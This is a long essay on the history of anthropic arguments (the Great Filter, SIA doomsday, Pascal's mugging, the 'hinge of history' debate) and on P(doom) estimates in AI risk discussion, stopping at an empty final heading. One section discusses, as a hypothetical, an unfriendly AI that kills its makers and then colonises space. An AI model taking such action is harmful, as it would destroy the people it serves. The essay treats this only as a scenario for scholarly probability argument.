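Hanson was concerned for a different reason, the Great Filter, which Bostrom later discussed in *Existential Risks*. In *The Great Filter* (1998), finished less than three weeks after the critique, he listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe: the right star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and an explosion of colonisation. He argued that some members of any competitive species will spread if they can, even if most prefer to stay at home, and that they will visibly alter the places they use. Nobody has done this around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

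We can't easily tell which from the history of life. Hanson compares the problem to having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You will nearly always fail. But in the rare cases when you succeed, the last two locks take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The fossil record is like a record of one of those successful hours, because we would not be here if evolution had run out of time. Hanson estimated that it contains seven to nine hard steps of roughly 300 million years each.

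Hanson added the right sort of planet and our own survival to nine of these, making eleven steps. If one candidate in a hundred gets through each step on average, one in 10²² gets through them all, which is enough to explain the silence. If the difficulty is spread evenly, our chance of surviving to colonise space is 1 per cent. He did not offer this as a forecast, since the difficulty need not be spread evenly, and he thought most of it probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence.

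Hanson told readers that his worry about the Great Filter had a different basis from the arguments of Gott and Leslie, whose strength depended much more on auxiliary assumptions. The Great Filter argument does not use birth ranks, and the choice of reference class does not affect it. He still sent readers to Leslie's book for a long list of disasters that might be the filter, and he thanked Leslie, Carter, Bostrom and Sandberg for comments.

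### Grace's second doomsday argument

Katja Grace, then a student at the Australian National University, was at one time a visiting fellow at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*. In *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010), a post on her blog Meteuphoric, she applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the Great Filter. SIA was popular partly because it protects people from the ordinary doomsday argument, but she argued that if we accept it, we are doomed anyway.

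The example in *SIA doomsday* has three planets and three stages of life, with our civilisation at the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage, but the filter may lie before the first stage, between the first stage and ours, or ahead of us. If each inhabited stage on each planet counts as one population, these three possible worlds have 3, 5 and 7 populations, so SIA changes their odds from 1:1:1 to 3:5:7. The middle stage has 1, 1 and 3 populations in these worlds, and updating on our being at that stage changes the odds to 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead of us therefore rises from one third to three fifths.

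The shift is much larger with realistic numbers of planets. Suppose there are a million planets, and a civilisation from one of them will colonise the galaxy. If the filter comes early, only that civilisation reaches our stage. If the filter comes late, 100,000 civilisations reach our stage and all but one of them fail. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then applied SIA, would favour the late filter by 100,000 to 1. Her estimate of humanity's chance of colonising the galaxy would fall from about a half to about one in 50,000.

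In the ordinary doomsday argument, our birth rank cancels this shift. It cannot do so here, because the extra people live on other planets at the same stage as us rather than later.

Hanson had accepted the crucial step twelve years earlier. On the Extropian list, Bostrom asked him to suppose, with even odds, that intelligent life evolves on either one in ten Earth-like planets or one in a thousand. In a message headed *Re: Doomsday Example*, Hanson (1998) agreed that finding intelligent life on Earth should make him more confident that the figure was one in ten. If he gave the evidence its full weight, the odds would be 100 to 1. Bostrom asked what had happened to the selection effect Hanson had written about, since nobody could ask the question on a planet without intelligent life.

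Grace's conclusion needs several assumptions besides SIA. One is that almost no civilisation colonises space, so that an easier past implies a harder future. Another is that a late filter has a reasonable prior probability, though it need not be large. With a prior of 1 per cent, the example still gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the filter is ahead. Only a prior below one in 100,000 would avoid the conclusion, but somebody could defend such a figure, because a late filter must stop 99,999 civilisations out of 100,000, however different they are. Asteroids would miss some civilisations by luck, so they are not reliable enough. Hanson had already complained that theories in which every society destroys itself or gives up expansion offer no reason to expect such reliability.

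The most obvious objection is to SIA itself. Grace's argument applies the reasoning of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher to planets instead of theories of physics, so someone who finds the philosopher's certainty absurd has the same reason to reject Grace's argument.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* is a later criticism that accepts SIA. In Grace's example, one civilisation succeeds wherever the filter is, and it might then simulate many histories like ours. If it runs a million simulations, the early-filter world contains 1,000,001 civilisations that seem to be at our stage and the late-filter world contains 1,100,000. This reduces the odds in favour of the late filter from 100,000 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1. Under SIA, we would then almost certainly live in a simulation, but we would have almost no evidence that the filter is ahead. This seems a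 strong reply, because anyone who uses SIA to multiply probabilities by the number of civilisations like ours has no obvious reason to leave out the simulated ones.

Later in 2010 Grace tried to make the conclusion independent of SIA. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace 2010), she tested SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning, which favours worlds where somebody is more likely to have exactly your experiences. At most one of the three can be correct, but in her blog summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she reports that they all basically favour larger filters ahead of us, so we should raise our estimates of extinction whichever is correct.

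SSA is the weakest of the three because its result depends on the reference class. If the class includes everybody at our stage and everybody in the colonising civilisation, which has a thousand times as many people as a civilisation like ours, then people at our stage make up 0.1 per cent of the class if the filter was early and 99 per cent if it is late. SSA then favours the late filter by about 990 to 1, which Grace recognises is essentially the ordinary doomsday argument. If the class includes only people at our stage, they make up all of it in both cases, and SSA favours neither. Anyone who follows Bostrom in leaving the people of the far future out of the class can therefore accept SSA without changing their estimate.

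### Why an AI that takes over the universe is a poor filter

Grace also argued in November 2010 that an AI that kills everybody and then expands has got past the filter. This mattered to people worried about AI, who feared a machine that destroys its makers and then uses everything within reach for some goal of its own. Such a machine would be an excellent coloniser. Hanson had listed machine intelligences among the likeliest space travellers, and his reasoning does not require colonists to be alive or friendly.

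We would also probably see the expansion coming. If it began a million light years away and moved at half the speed of light, we could see its effects for a million years before it arrived. The warning would shrink to 250,000 years at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and to about 1,000 years at 99.9 per cent.

One reader of the LessWrong post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI") replied that the warning we would get of an expanding AI vanishes as its speed approaches that of light. Nobody is left to look at the sky from a planet that an AI has already taken apart, so everyone who can look will see nothing. This is a good objection to treating the empty sky as proof that no AI is expanding. It would not make AI the filter, though, because civilisations would then be expanding without our being able to see them. The Earth's late formation also counts against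 frequent expansions, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave about vacuum decay.

None of this shows that AI is safe. If the filter was early, we may be the first civilisation in our part of the universe to build such machines, and we can't infer from the silence how that will go. An AI could also kill its makers and then stop or break down. Such an AI could be the filter, but only if nearly every civilisation built one and nearly all of these AIs failed to spread.

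If Grace's argument is accepted in full, an expanding AI is very unlikely to destroy us. In the late-filter world of a million planets, only one civilisation in 100,000 leads to any expansion, whether by its own people or by a machine that replaced them, so the probability can't be higher than that. Something else must nearly always stop civilisations first. A reader of *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* noticed that this makes AI less of a concern relative to other dangers. Anyone who thinks, from what she knows about machines, that an AI takeover is fairly likely therefore has evidence against the late filter, and cannot use that filter to support her fear.

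### A penalty on claims of great influence

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to reason correctly about probability, so he cared about puzzles that most people would dismiss as silly. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact way to write huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

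The threat to kill so many people unless paid is almost certainly a lie. But on a common way of making Occam's razor precise, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description, and even an enormous number of lives can have a very short description. The number of lives threatened can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. An AI that multiplied the two would pay, and such threats would come to govern everything it did. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no satisfactory solution.

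Hanson suggested one in reply. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest, so you should think it extremely improbable that you are one of the few. Suppose that a mugger threatens n people, and that the chance of such a situation existing somewhere is p. The chance that you are the person whose five dollars matter is then about p/n, and the expected number of lives at stake is:

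n × (p/n) = p

Threatening more people no longer helps the mugger. If he threatens a trillion people and p is one in a million, the expected loss falls from a million lives to a millionth of a life.

The doomsday argument also divides by the number of people, but uses birth rank instead of a position of power. In both cases, you distrust a hypothesis because it would make your own place extraordinary. The penalty shares a weakness with the doomsday argument, because SIA cancels the 1/n and fully restores the mugger's threat. Someone who uses SIA to reject the doomsday argument therefore cannot easily use the penalty to dismiss that threat.

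Yudkowsky took the idea further in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and found that it creates an opposite problem that is hardly better, because no evidence could convince you that the stranger is telling the truth. Suppose he offers to save a googolplex of lives, and you give this a probability below one in a googolplex. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. You should apparently still disbelieve him, since any experience is far more likely than that to be faked or hallucinated.

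Some of Hanson's readers thought the penalty was only a patch. It does nothing if the mugger threatens a single victim with an unimaginably long life of pain, because there is then no large group in which your position would be improbable. Others preferred to limit how much any outcome can matter. Hanson admitted he had not thought much about his suggestion when he made it. He agreed that it seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected somebody to find a new case that it couldn't handle.

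### Yudkowsky and Wei Dai on anthropic probability

Yudkowsky had already found a problem with probabilities of this kind in 2009. In his example, a coin toss decides how 20 copies of you wake up. On heads, 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. If you wake in a green room, the probability of heads seems to be 90 per cent. Someone then offers everybody in a green room a deal that pays $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red one. The copies all reason alike, so they will all accept or all refuse.

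If the coin lands heads, the group gains 18 − 6 = $12, and if it lands tails, the group loses 54 − 2 = $52. With a 90 per cent chance of heads, accepting gains $5.60 on average, so you accept. But before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and a plan to accept loses $20 on average. You would have paid to stop yourself from accepting, although the group learned nothing new when you woke in a green room, since some of you were bound to.

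Wei Dai, whom Bostrom had thanked in his thesis, proposed not updating at all. In his updateless decision theory, you choose the plan that does best by the probabilities you had at the start, then follow it in whichever room you wake up. You refuse the deal, and you never need to work out the probability of heads from inside a green room. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory is similar. Learning your birth rank would be like learning the colour of your room, so it could affect what you do only through the plan, and the calculation would still use the ordinary chance of extinction.

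Dai was also willing to give up the idea that such probabilities measure anything in the world. On one view he took seriously, every possible universe exists, and the weights we give them express how much we care about each. Yudkowsky did not go so far. He deliberately gave an obviously wrong name, "magical reality fluid", to whatever makes some observers more probable than others, so that he would not mistake his confusion for a solution.

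## Effective altruists on whether we live at the most influential time (2013 to 2022)

In the 2010s effective altruists met the difficulty that Hanson's penalty on claims of great influence was meant to address, but with a claim that many of them believed, unlike the mugger's. They were longtermists, who saw improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, and they thought people alive now could affect whether humanity had a long future. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013, according to which lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives, even on very conservative assumptions about the future population. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future people.

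If 10¹⁶ people may follow us, and this century decides whether they do, then the roughly 8 billion people alive now are among the most important who will ever live. Someone picked at random from 10¹⁶ people would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being one of those 8 billion.

Parfit had made the claim without considering the odds. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020, published in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy), MacAskill observes that Parfit simply asserted this in his written work. Parfit did offer one reason in a 2015 talk, that we will be in less danger once we have spread to other planets.

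### MacAskill's case against the hinge

The philosopher William MacAskill first published his doubts on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which described two views that would make Parfit right. The first, which comes from Carl Sagan, is that we are passing through a "time of perils", when we have the power to destroy ourselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it, and that the risk will later fall to a very low level. The second, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that somebody will soon build a superintelligence whose goals, or whose controllers' goals, will govern the rest of history.

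MacAskill defined the influence of a time as the expected good that a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer whose choices could have changed all later history was not influential if he had no way of knowing it. The definition suits MacAskill's question of whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5 per cent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. An altruist who cares about the distant future therefore needs a special reason to spend today, and living at the most influential time would be one.

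MacAskill's main argument starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), like the doomsday argument. If n people will ever live, your chance of being among the m people who have most of some quality is m/n, before you look at any evidence about yourself. Your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential people ever is:

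10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 1 in 10¹⁸

He compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. In the 2019 post, he counted centuries instead of people and reached a prior of 1 in 100,000.

MacAskill thought the claim that we live at the hinge of history was "fishy", in the way that a suspicious deal of cards is. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe our eyes when we see the cards. But if every suit is dealt in perfect order, we suspect that the dealer never shuffled, because that would make the order likely. For the hinge of history, the alternative explanation is that we are reasoning badly, and there are obvious ways we might be. Events around us are easier to notice than events in other centuries, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously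 would like the danger to look large. MacAskill cites the Chinese statesman Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

The evidence would have to be extremely strong to overcome such a prior. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 means multiplying the odds by about 10,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies them by about 3, and the case for the hinge consists of informal arguments. MacAskill also supposed that people at the real hinge would certainly have seeming evidence of it, and that people in one other century in a hundred would too. Having such evidence would then raise the probability only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. After allowing for everything unusual about the present, he put the probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called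 those figures "very made-up and very unstable".

One reader answered with examples of people who arguably made the opposite mistake, denying that their own age was special. Lucretius thought that Greece and Rome seemed inventive only because the world was young, and Newton explained the progress of his own day as humanity making up for lost time after comets had wiped out earlier species. MacAskill replied that this does not help the other side much, because the fact that people sometimes miss a special time does not mean that those who think they have found one are right.

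Leslie and MacAskill both use the self-sampling assumption, but they start from different premises. Leslie started from his place in the order of births and inferred how many people would follow. MacAskill assumes that a vast number will follow and concludes that we are probably not exceptionally influential. He accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which neutralises the doomsday argument, and thinks his own argument survives it. A reader of his post listed three possible explanations for why we seem both very early and very influential: we are extremely lucky; we are not really early, because the future is short or we live in a simulation; or early people have no special influence. Leslie's argument favours a short future, while MacAskill's favours the view that our influence is ordinary.

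### Ord's prior

Toby Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied under the post that the argument depended mostly on its prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Events such as extinction or the permanent triumph of one set of values can happen only once, so if one happens early, it cannot happen later. A prior for such an event should therefore fall over time instead of staying level for a million centuries.

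Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has some fixed chance of happening in each period, and you start out thinking every value of that chance equally likely. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is:

1 / (n + 2)

Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by this measure the next century is about a twentieth of human history, which gives a probability of about 5 per cent. Ord preferred a different assumption about the unknown chance, which gives 2.5 per cent. Starting from either figure, only modest evidence is needed to reach 10 per cent.

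| Prior | Starting probability | Factor by which the evidence must multiply the odds to reach 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people | 1 in 10¹⁸ | About 10¹⁷ |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| MacAskill, counting centuries | 1 in 100,000 | About 11,000 |
| Ord's preferred version, counting lives | 2.5 per cent | 4.3 |
| Ord, Laplace's rule, counting lives | 5 per cent | 2.1 |

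The rows describe slightly different claims. Ord's figures are for a decisive event in the next century, while MacAskill was asking whether we are among the people with the most influence. He objected that Laplace's rule gives silly answers to questions like his. The first person ever born would have to think it 50 per cent likely that she was the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether counting starts with the origin of our species, of mammals or of industry.

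Ord accepted that the rule does not suit strength or beauty when the total population is known, but he wanted to use it for events that cannot happen again once they have happened. He also thought a uniform prior proved too much. If humanity went extinct next century, it would be no surprise to learn that this century or the next was the most influential. A prior of one in a million that a given century is the most influential therefore makes extinction next century nearly impossible before anyone has looked at the dangers. This objection seems right, and another reader showed how large the error could be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century, and that otherwise humanity lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The chance that this century is the most influential is then 10 per cent plus a thousandth of the other 90, or 10.09 per cent, but dividing one by the average number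 of centuries gives 0.11 per cent.

MacAskill agreed that he had handled the averaging badly and restated his claim. He was asking how likely it is that we live at the most influential time and also have an enormous future ahead, since that is the case in which longtermists think they can do the most good.

Ord's 5 per cent gives less support to that combined claim than it seems to, because most of that probability comes from short futures. He noted that his prior is the one Gott's version of the doomsday argument produces. In that version, the chance that the total number of people will exceed k times the number so far is 1/k, so the chance that we are in the first millionth is one in a million. When a reader pointed this out, Ord said he had once wondered whether the doomsday argument made the expected size of the future small, and had found that it did not. A total between 10 and 100 times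 the number so far is ten times as likely as one between 100 and 1,000 times, but the populations in the second range are ten times larger. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the average, and because there are infinitely many ranges, the average is infinite.

Ord warned that this result might be brittle, and it is. With 100 billion births so far, each tenfold range of possible population sizes adds about 230 billion people to the expected total. If we were sure that there could never be more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, there would be 89 such ranges, and the expected total would be only about 20 trillion, roughly 500 times fewer than the 10¹⁶ implied by Bostrom's calculation. Anyone who takes Gott's prior literally should therefore care much less about the distant future than Bostrom did, unless they put no limit on its size.

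### Shulman on being early

Carl Shulman, who advised donors on existential risk, gave two reasons in the comments to expect the most influential times to come early. First, a person or a donation is a larger part of a small world than of a large one, and there may be billions of times as many people if they settle other galaxies. Second, by the time later generations live, an earlier event may already have settled civilisation's future. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation dies out or becomes permanently fixed in some form, the chance that its future is still undecided after 10,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. People who live after that will almost certainly be too late to influence it.

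MacAskill called these powerful arguments and regretted leaving them out. His remaining reservation was that living in a small population does not make people influential if they have no opportunities or do not know what to do. If nobody could steer the long-run future until computers were the size of solar systems, the most influential people would live when the population was very large.

How far Shulman's point reduces the improbability depends on whether we may use what we already know about our place in history. Suppose that he is right and the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion or so. MacAskill's 1 in 10¹⁸ then splits into two parts:

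(10¹¹ / 10²⁴) × (10⁶ / 10¹¹) = 10⁻¹³ × 10⁻⁵

The first part is the chance of living this early in a history of a trillion trillion people, and the second is the chance of being among the most influential million given that one lives this early. We know roughly when we live, so if the future is vast, we already know that we are early. Evidence that we are among the most influential then has to overcome only the second part, which is 1 in 100,000. A defender of the doomsday argument would say that the low chance of living this early is still evidence against a vast future. MacAskill cannot say that, because he accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), which cancels that evidence.

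Shulman thought 1960 may well have been a much better time than the present for an altruist to reduce long-run risks, because hardly anybody else was trying. By then, pioneers such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann had already discussed machine intelligence and global disaster, and people had worried about biological weapons for decades. He found it more plausible that ours is the most influential century remaining than the most influential ever. The comparison with future centuries is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to save.

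In the published chapter, MacAskill granted that civilisation's present small size should greatly raise the probability that we live at the most influential time. He thought rapid growth was an even better argument. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours can last only a short part of history. Someone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Divided equally among a hundred centuries, that gives each century 0.1 per cent, the bottom of the range he had given in 2019.

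MacAskill therefore accepted that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but not that they are us. His positive reason for expecting them later was that knowledge keeps improving. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and we would rather he had passed his money on to us than spent it on his own idea of the good. People in 2400 may feel the same way about us. Shulman replied that early spending can be unusually valuable because so little has been done, so founding a field such as AI safety achieves far more per person than enlarging it by 1 per cent later.

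### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at the Global Priorities Institute, left the length of the future open. He defined a person's importance as the largest expected difference, good or bad, that she could make to the total value of human history. By this definition, someone who could help prevent extinction but refuses is still important. He then asked what we can infer from our importance about how long humanity will last.

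In his example, 100 billion people ever live under Doom Soon and 100 trillion under Doom Late. In both cases, the time of perils contains 10 billion people, who are equally important and matter more than everyone else. They are 10 per cent of humanity under Doom Soon and 0.01 per cent under Doom Late. If you are a random human, you are therefore 1,000 times more likely to be one of them under Doom Soon. Finding that you are one raises a 5 per cent chance of Doom Soon to 98 per cent, exactly as in the original argument.

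Mogensen thinks that the original argument fails, and that his version avoids the flaw. His diagnosis has several steps.

1. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Doom Late by 1,000.
2. You know that you are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever hypothesis is true. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be at this spot under Doom Soon, so the odds return to where they began.
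3. Learning your birth rank seems to shift them by 1,000 again. But since somebody occupies your spot even under Doom Soon, you already know that you come before everyone who exists only under Doom Late. Your exact rank adds nothing to this.
4. Knowing that you are here now does not tell you how important you are. Importance is therefore fresh evidence, and SIA has nothing left to cancel it with.

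The third step relies on the rule that a fact cannot change your opinion if it follows from what you already know. If a witness has told you that a mugger wore a blue jumper, you learn nothing more from hearing that, according to the witness, the mugger either wore a blue jumper or was a green elephant.

The last step seems to be a mistake, even on Mogensen's own figures. By the third step you know that you are among the first 100 billion people. The same 10 billion of them are important under both Doom Soon and Doom Late, so your chance of being important is 10 per cent either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and learning that you are important leaves the probability of Doom Soon at 5 per cent, just as finding a scratch on your ball would tell you nothing if scratches were equally common in both of Bostrom's urns. The ratio of 1,000 is correct only for someone who does not yet know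 that she lives early, and SIA still applies to her in full.

The new argument adds nothing for people who reject SIA either. Their birth rank has already raised their probability of doom to 98 per cent, and their importance doesn't change it. The two doomsday arguments therefore seem to succeed or fail together.

Mogensen did not insist on the gloomy conclusion, and looked for beliefs about our place in history that would make us less exceptional. One is that the risk stays high permanently, but this hardly helps, because at 15 per cent a century humanity would have a better than even chance of being extinct within 450 years and a 99 per cent chance within 3,000. Another is that the risk falls and then rises again when the stars burn out, in about 10¹⁴ years. The danger we face would then be ordinary, but we would still be unusually important, since the people at the end would have far fewer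 future lives to save.

Mogensen leaned towards a third possibility, that we can barely affect the long-run future. The world's problems may be so large and complicated that nothing you or I do has a lasting effect, and we may be as helpless as "a herd of triceratops" watching the asteroid arrive. If so, we don't have the unusual importance that would be evidence of doom. This answer would be uncomfortable for a longtermist, because it also weakens the case for working to prevent extinction. Mogensen said he did not know whether it weakened that case enough to change our priorities.

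The objection to the fourth step makes this escape unnecessary, though we may be powerless for other reasons. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence.

### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. He built this total from separate estimates for particular dangers, including about one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. MacAskill notes that almost two-thirds of the total comes from misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals we do not share.

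Ord's figure does not seem to include a doomsday shift, for the same reason as Bostrom's 25 per cent. If a shift of 1,000 to 1 had produced it, the odds before the shift would have been 1 to 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of one chance in ten from AI alone. In his exchange with MacAskill, Ord used Gott's reasoning only to show a possible starting estimate, which he expected the evidence to raise.

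### Karnofsky on the most important century

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of blog posts in 2021 that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He reasoned that AI might soon automate scientific research, and that the resulting technology could lead to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. He put the chance of AI that powerful by 2100 at about two in three.

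He answered the charge that this was too extraordinary by arguing that the alternatives are extraordinary too. Even on a more cautious view, in which the settlement of the galaxy begins in 500 or 100,000 years, we would still be living at the very beginning of civilization's history, because the galaxy should last for tens of billions of years. Someone who thinks settlement will never happen has to believe that something will stop our descendants for all that time.

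The reply works better against the cautious critic than against the sceptic, who can cite Hanson's Great Filter as a reason to expect that something does stop civilisations. Against the cautious critic, Karnofsky showed, as Shulman had, that we live early in history, but that does not single out this century. He also argued that present growth cannot last 10,000 years. If the most important century must fall within that period, the prior probability that it is this one is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000, and evidence would have to multiply the odds by 99 to make that as likely as not. MacAskill had mentioned that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Karnofsky needed evidence of about that strength, and he looked for it in forecasts of when machines would be able to do research.

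## The argument in the debate over AI risk (2022 to 2026)

P(doom), a different kind of forecast from Karnofsky's, became well known in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public about AI. People in the field asked one another for their estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines P(doom) as a person's subjective probability that AI will have an existentially catastrophic outcome. Depending on the speaker, this may mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation.

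### The origin of "P(doom)"

The term resembles Leslie's Doom Soon and could have come from him through the Extropians, some of whom later wrote for the rationalist blogs. In his 1998 debate with Bostrom, Hanson told them about a standard approach to "calculating the chance of doom".

The earliest known use of the abbreviation "p(doom)" dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler wondered in a LessWrong comment why people had consistently overestimated it. He suspected that they wanted attention or liked to see themselves as rescuers, and gave Rees's 50 per cent as an example of a figure that made people listen. He was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, and did not mention Leslie or birth ranks. No known document connects the abbreviation with the doomsday argument, and "doom" is a common enough word that two groups could have chosen it separately.

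Yudkowsky dislikes the term P(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* was posted by someone who had assumed that he invented it and was surprised to find him asking people to drop it. Yudkowsky said he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates at parties for when AI would arrive, and that P(doom) had replaced the dates. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, because the answer shows how they think the danger works.

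### How people arrive at a number

There is no standard method for calculating P(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, each figure reflects one person's judgement about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to give it the right goals, how well institutions will govern it and how it might fail.

Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk, which vary widely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without giving a period. Assuming a constant annual risk, Hubinger's figure is at least 1 per cent a year and Williams's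 is about 33 per cent a year without intervention.

Some people estimate AI risk in steps. Bengio's 2023 estimate of about 20 per cent drew on a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that it would then turn against humanity, either on its own or at its users' direction. Separating the steps helps people see where they disagree, though each step is still a judgement.

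Grace, who had argued for doom from the self-indication assumption (SIA) in 2010, later led a large survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, the median answer for the next 100 years was 5 per cent. The mean was 14.4 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures than the rest.

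Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that experts disagree about AI risk partly because some know the main ideas in AI safety better than others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises this finding and describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

Researchers can now also ask AI models to estimate the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result in its title and leaves open whether the models really understand their own capabilities. The models learned from text in which many people give their own estimates, so the 10 per cent may largely repeat those estimates.

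Metaculus and other forecasting sites combine estimates by people who have a record on other questions. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the mean Metaculus forecast in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent, with AI contributing about 3 of those percentage points. A good record on elections or new technology is some reason to trust a forecaster, but nobody could score these forecasts if humanity died out.

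Other researchers model particular failures. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers the case in which people accidentally build a powerful AI that pursues goals they did not intend. Getting evidence about this, even indirectly, typically requires building powerful AI, which would increase any danger. The paper therefore looks for theoretical models that could show whether the arguments for extinction risk are sound. Even without producing a probability, such models can show which assumptions a forecaster is relying on.

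### What the doomsday argument would do to a forecast

None of these methods requires a birth rank, although forecasters could privately take theirs into account. For someone who thought the only possibilities were extinction by 2100 or a future with 1,000 times as many people, the doomsday argument would raise a 5 per cent probability of extinction to 98 per cent. If one Metaculus user in ten had answered 98 per cent, the mean would have been at least 9.8 per cent, nearly twice the actual figure. This test is rough, because someone who accepted the argument but also considered extinction in later centuries would spread the increase over more dates, but it suggests that few forecasters raise their estimates by the full amount.

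The argument comes up mostly on forums, and not very often there. Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, counted 44 earlier mentions in LessWrong's first 16 years, fewer than three a year. The essay jokingly applies Gott's formula to the mentions themselves, which gives a 95 per cent probability of between 1 and 1,716 more and an even chance that they will stop by 2041. The researcher Alexey Turchin made a similar calculation in 2018. Counting from 1993, he found an even chance that nobody would be thinking about the doomsday argument by 2043. The formula gives even odds that something will last as long again as it already has, and the two starting dates happened to put that point in the early 2040s.

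*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a LessWrong post, reports that people cite the doomsday argument as evidence for a high probability of doom, and rejects it. One objection is that nobody can draw a random sample from all humans until humanity is extinct, because the total is unknown until then. This is not quite right, since the calculation compares possible totals and doesn't need the true one.

One reader of the post made a better objection. Like Hanson, this reader argued that the reasoning makes sense only if souls wait for bodies. Another reader replied, much as Bostrom had, that most people who guess they are not among the earliest will be right.

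The discussion then turned to a shop that gives customers numbered tickets. One reader said that drawing ticket 20 would be good evidence that the shop will close soon if half the shops in town closed every evening and restarted their numbers, while the other half never closed. Suppose the first kind serves 100 customers before restarting and the second serves 10,000. Ticket 20 then favours the first kind by 100 to 1. The inference works because a shopper could have walked in at any time. The doomsday argument works only if something similar is true of births, which Sober had denied.

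### Whether AI minds count

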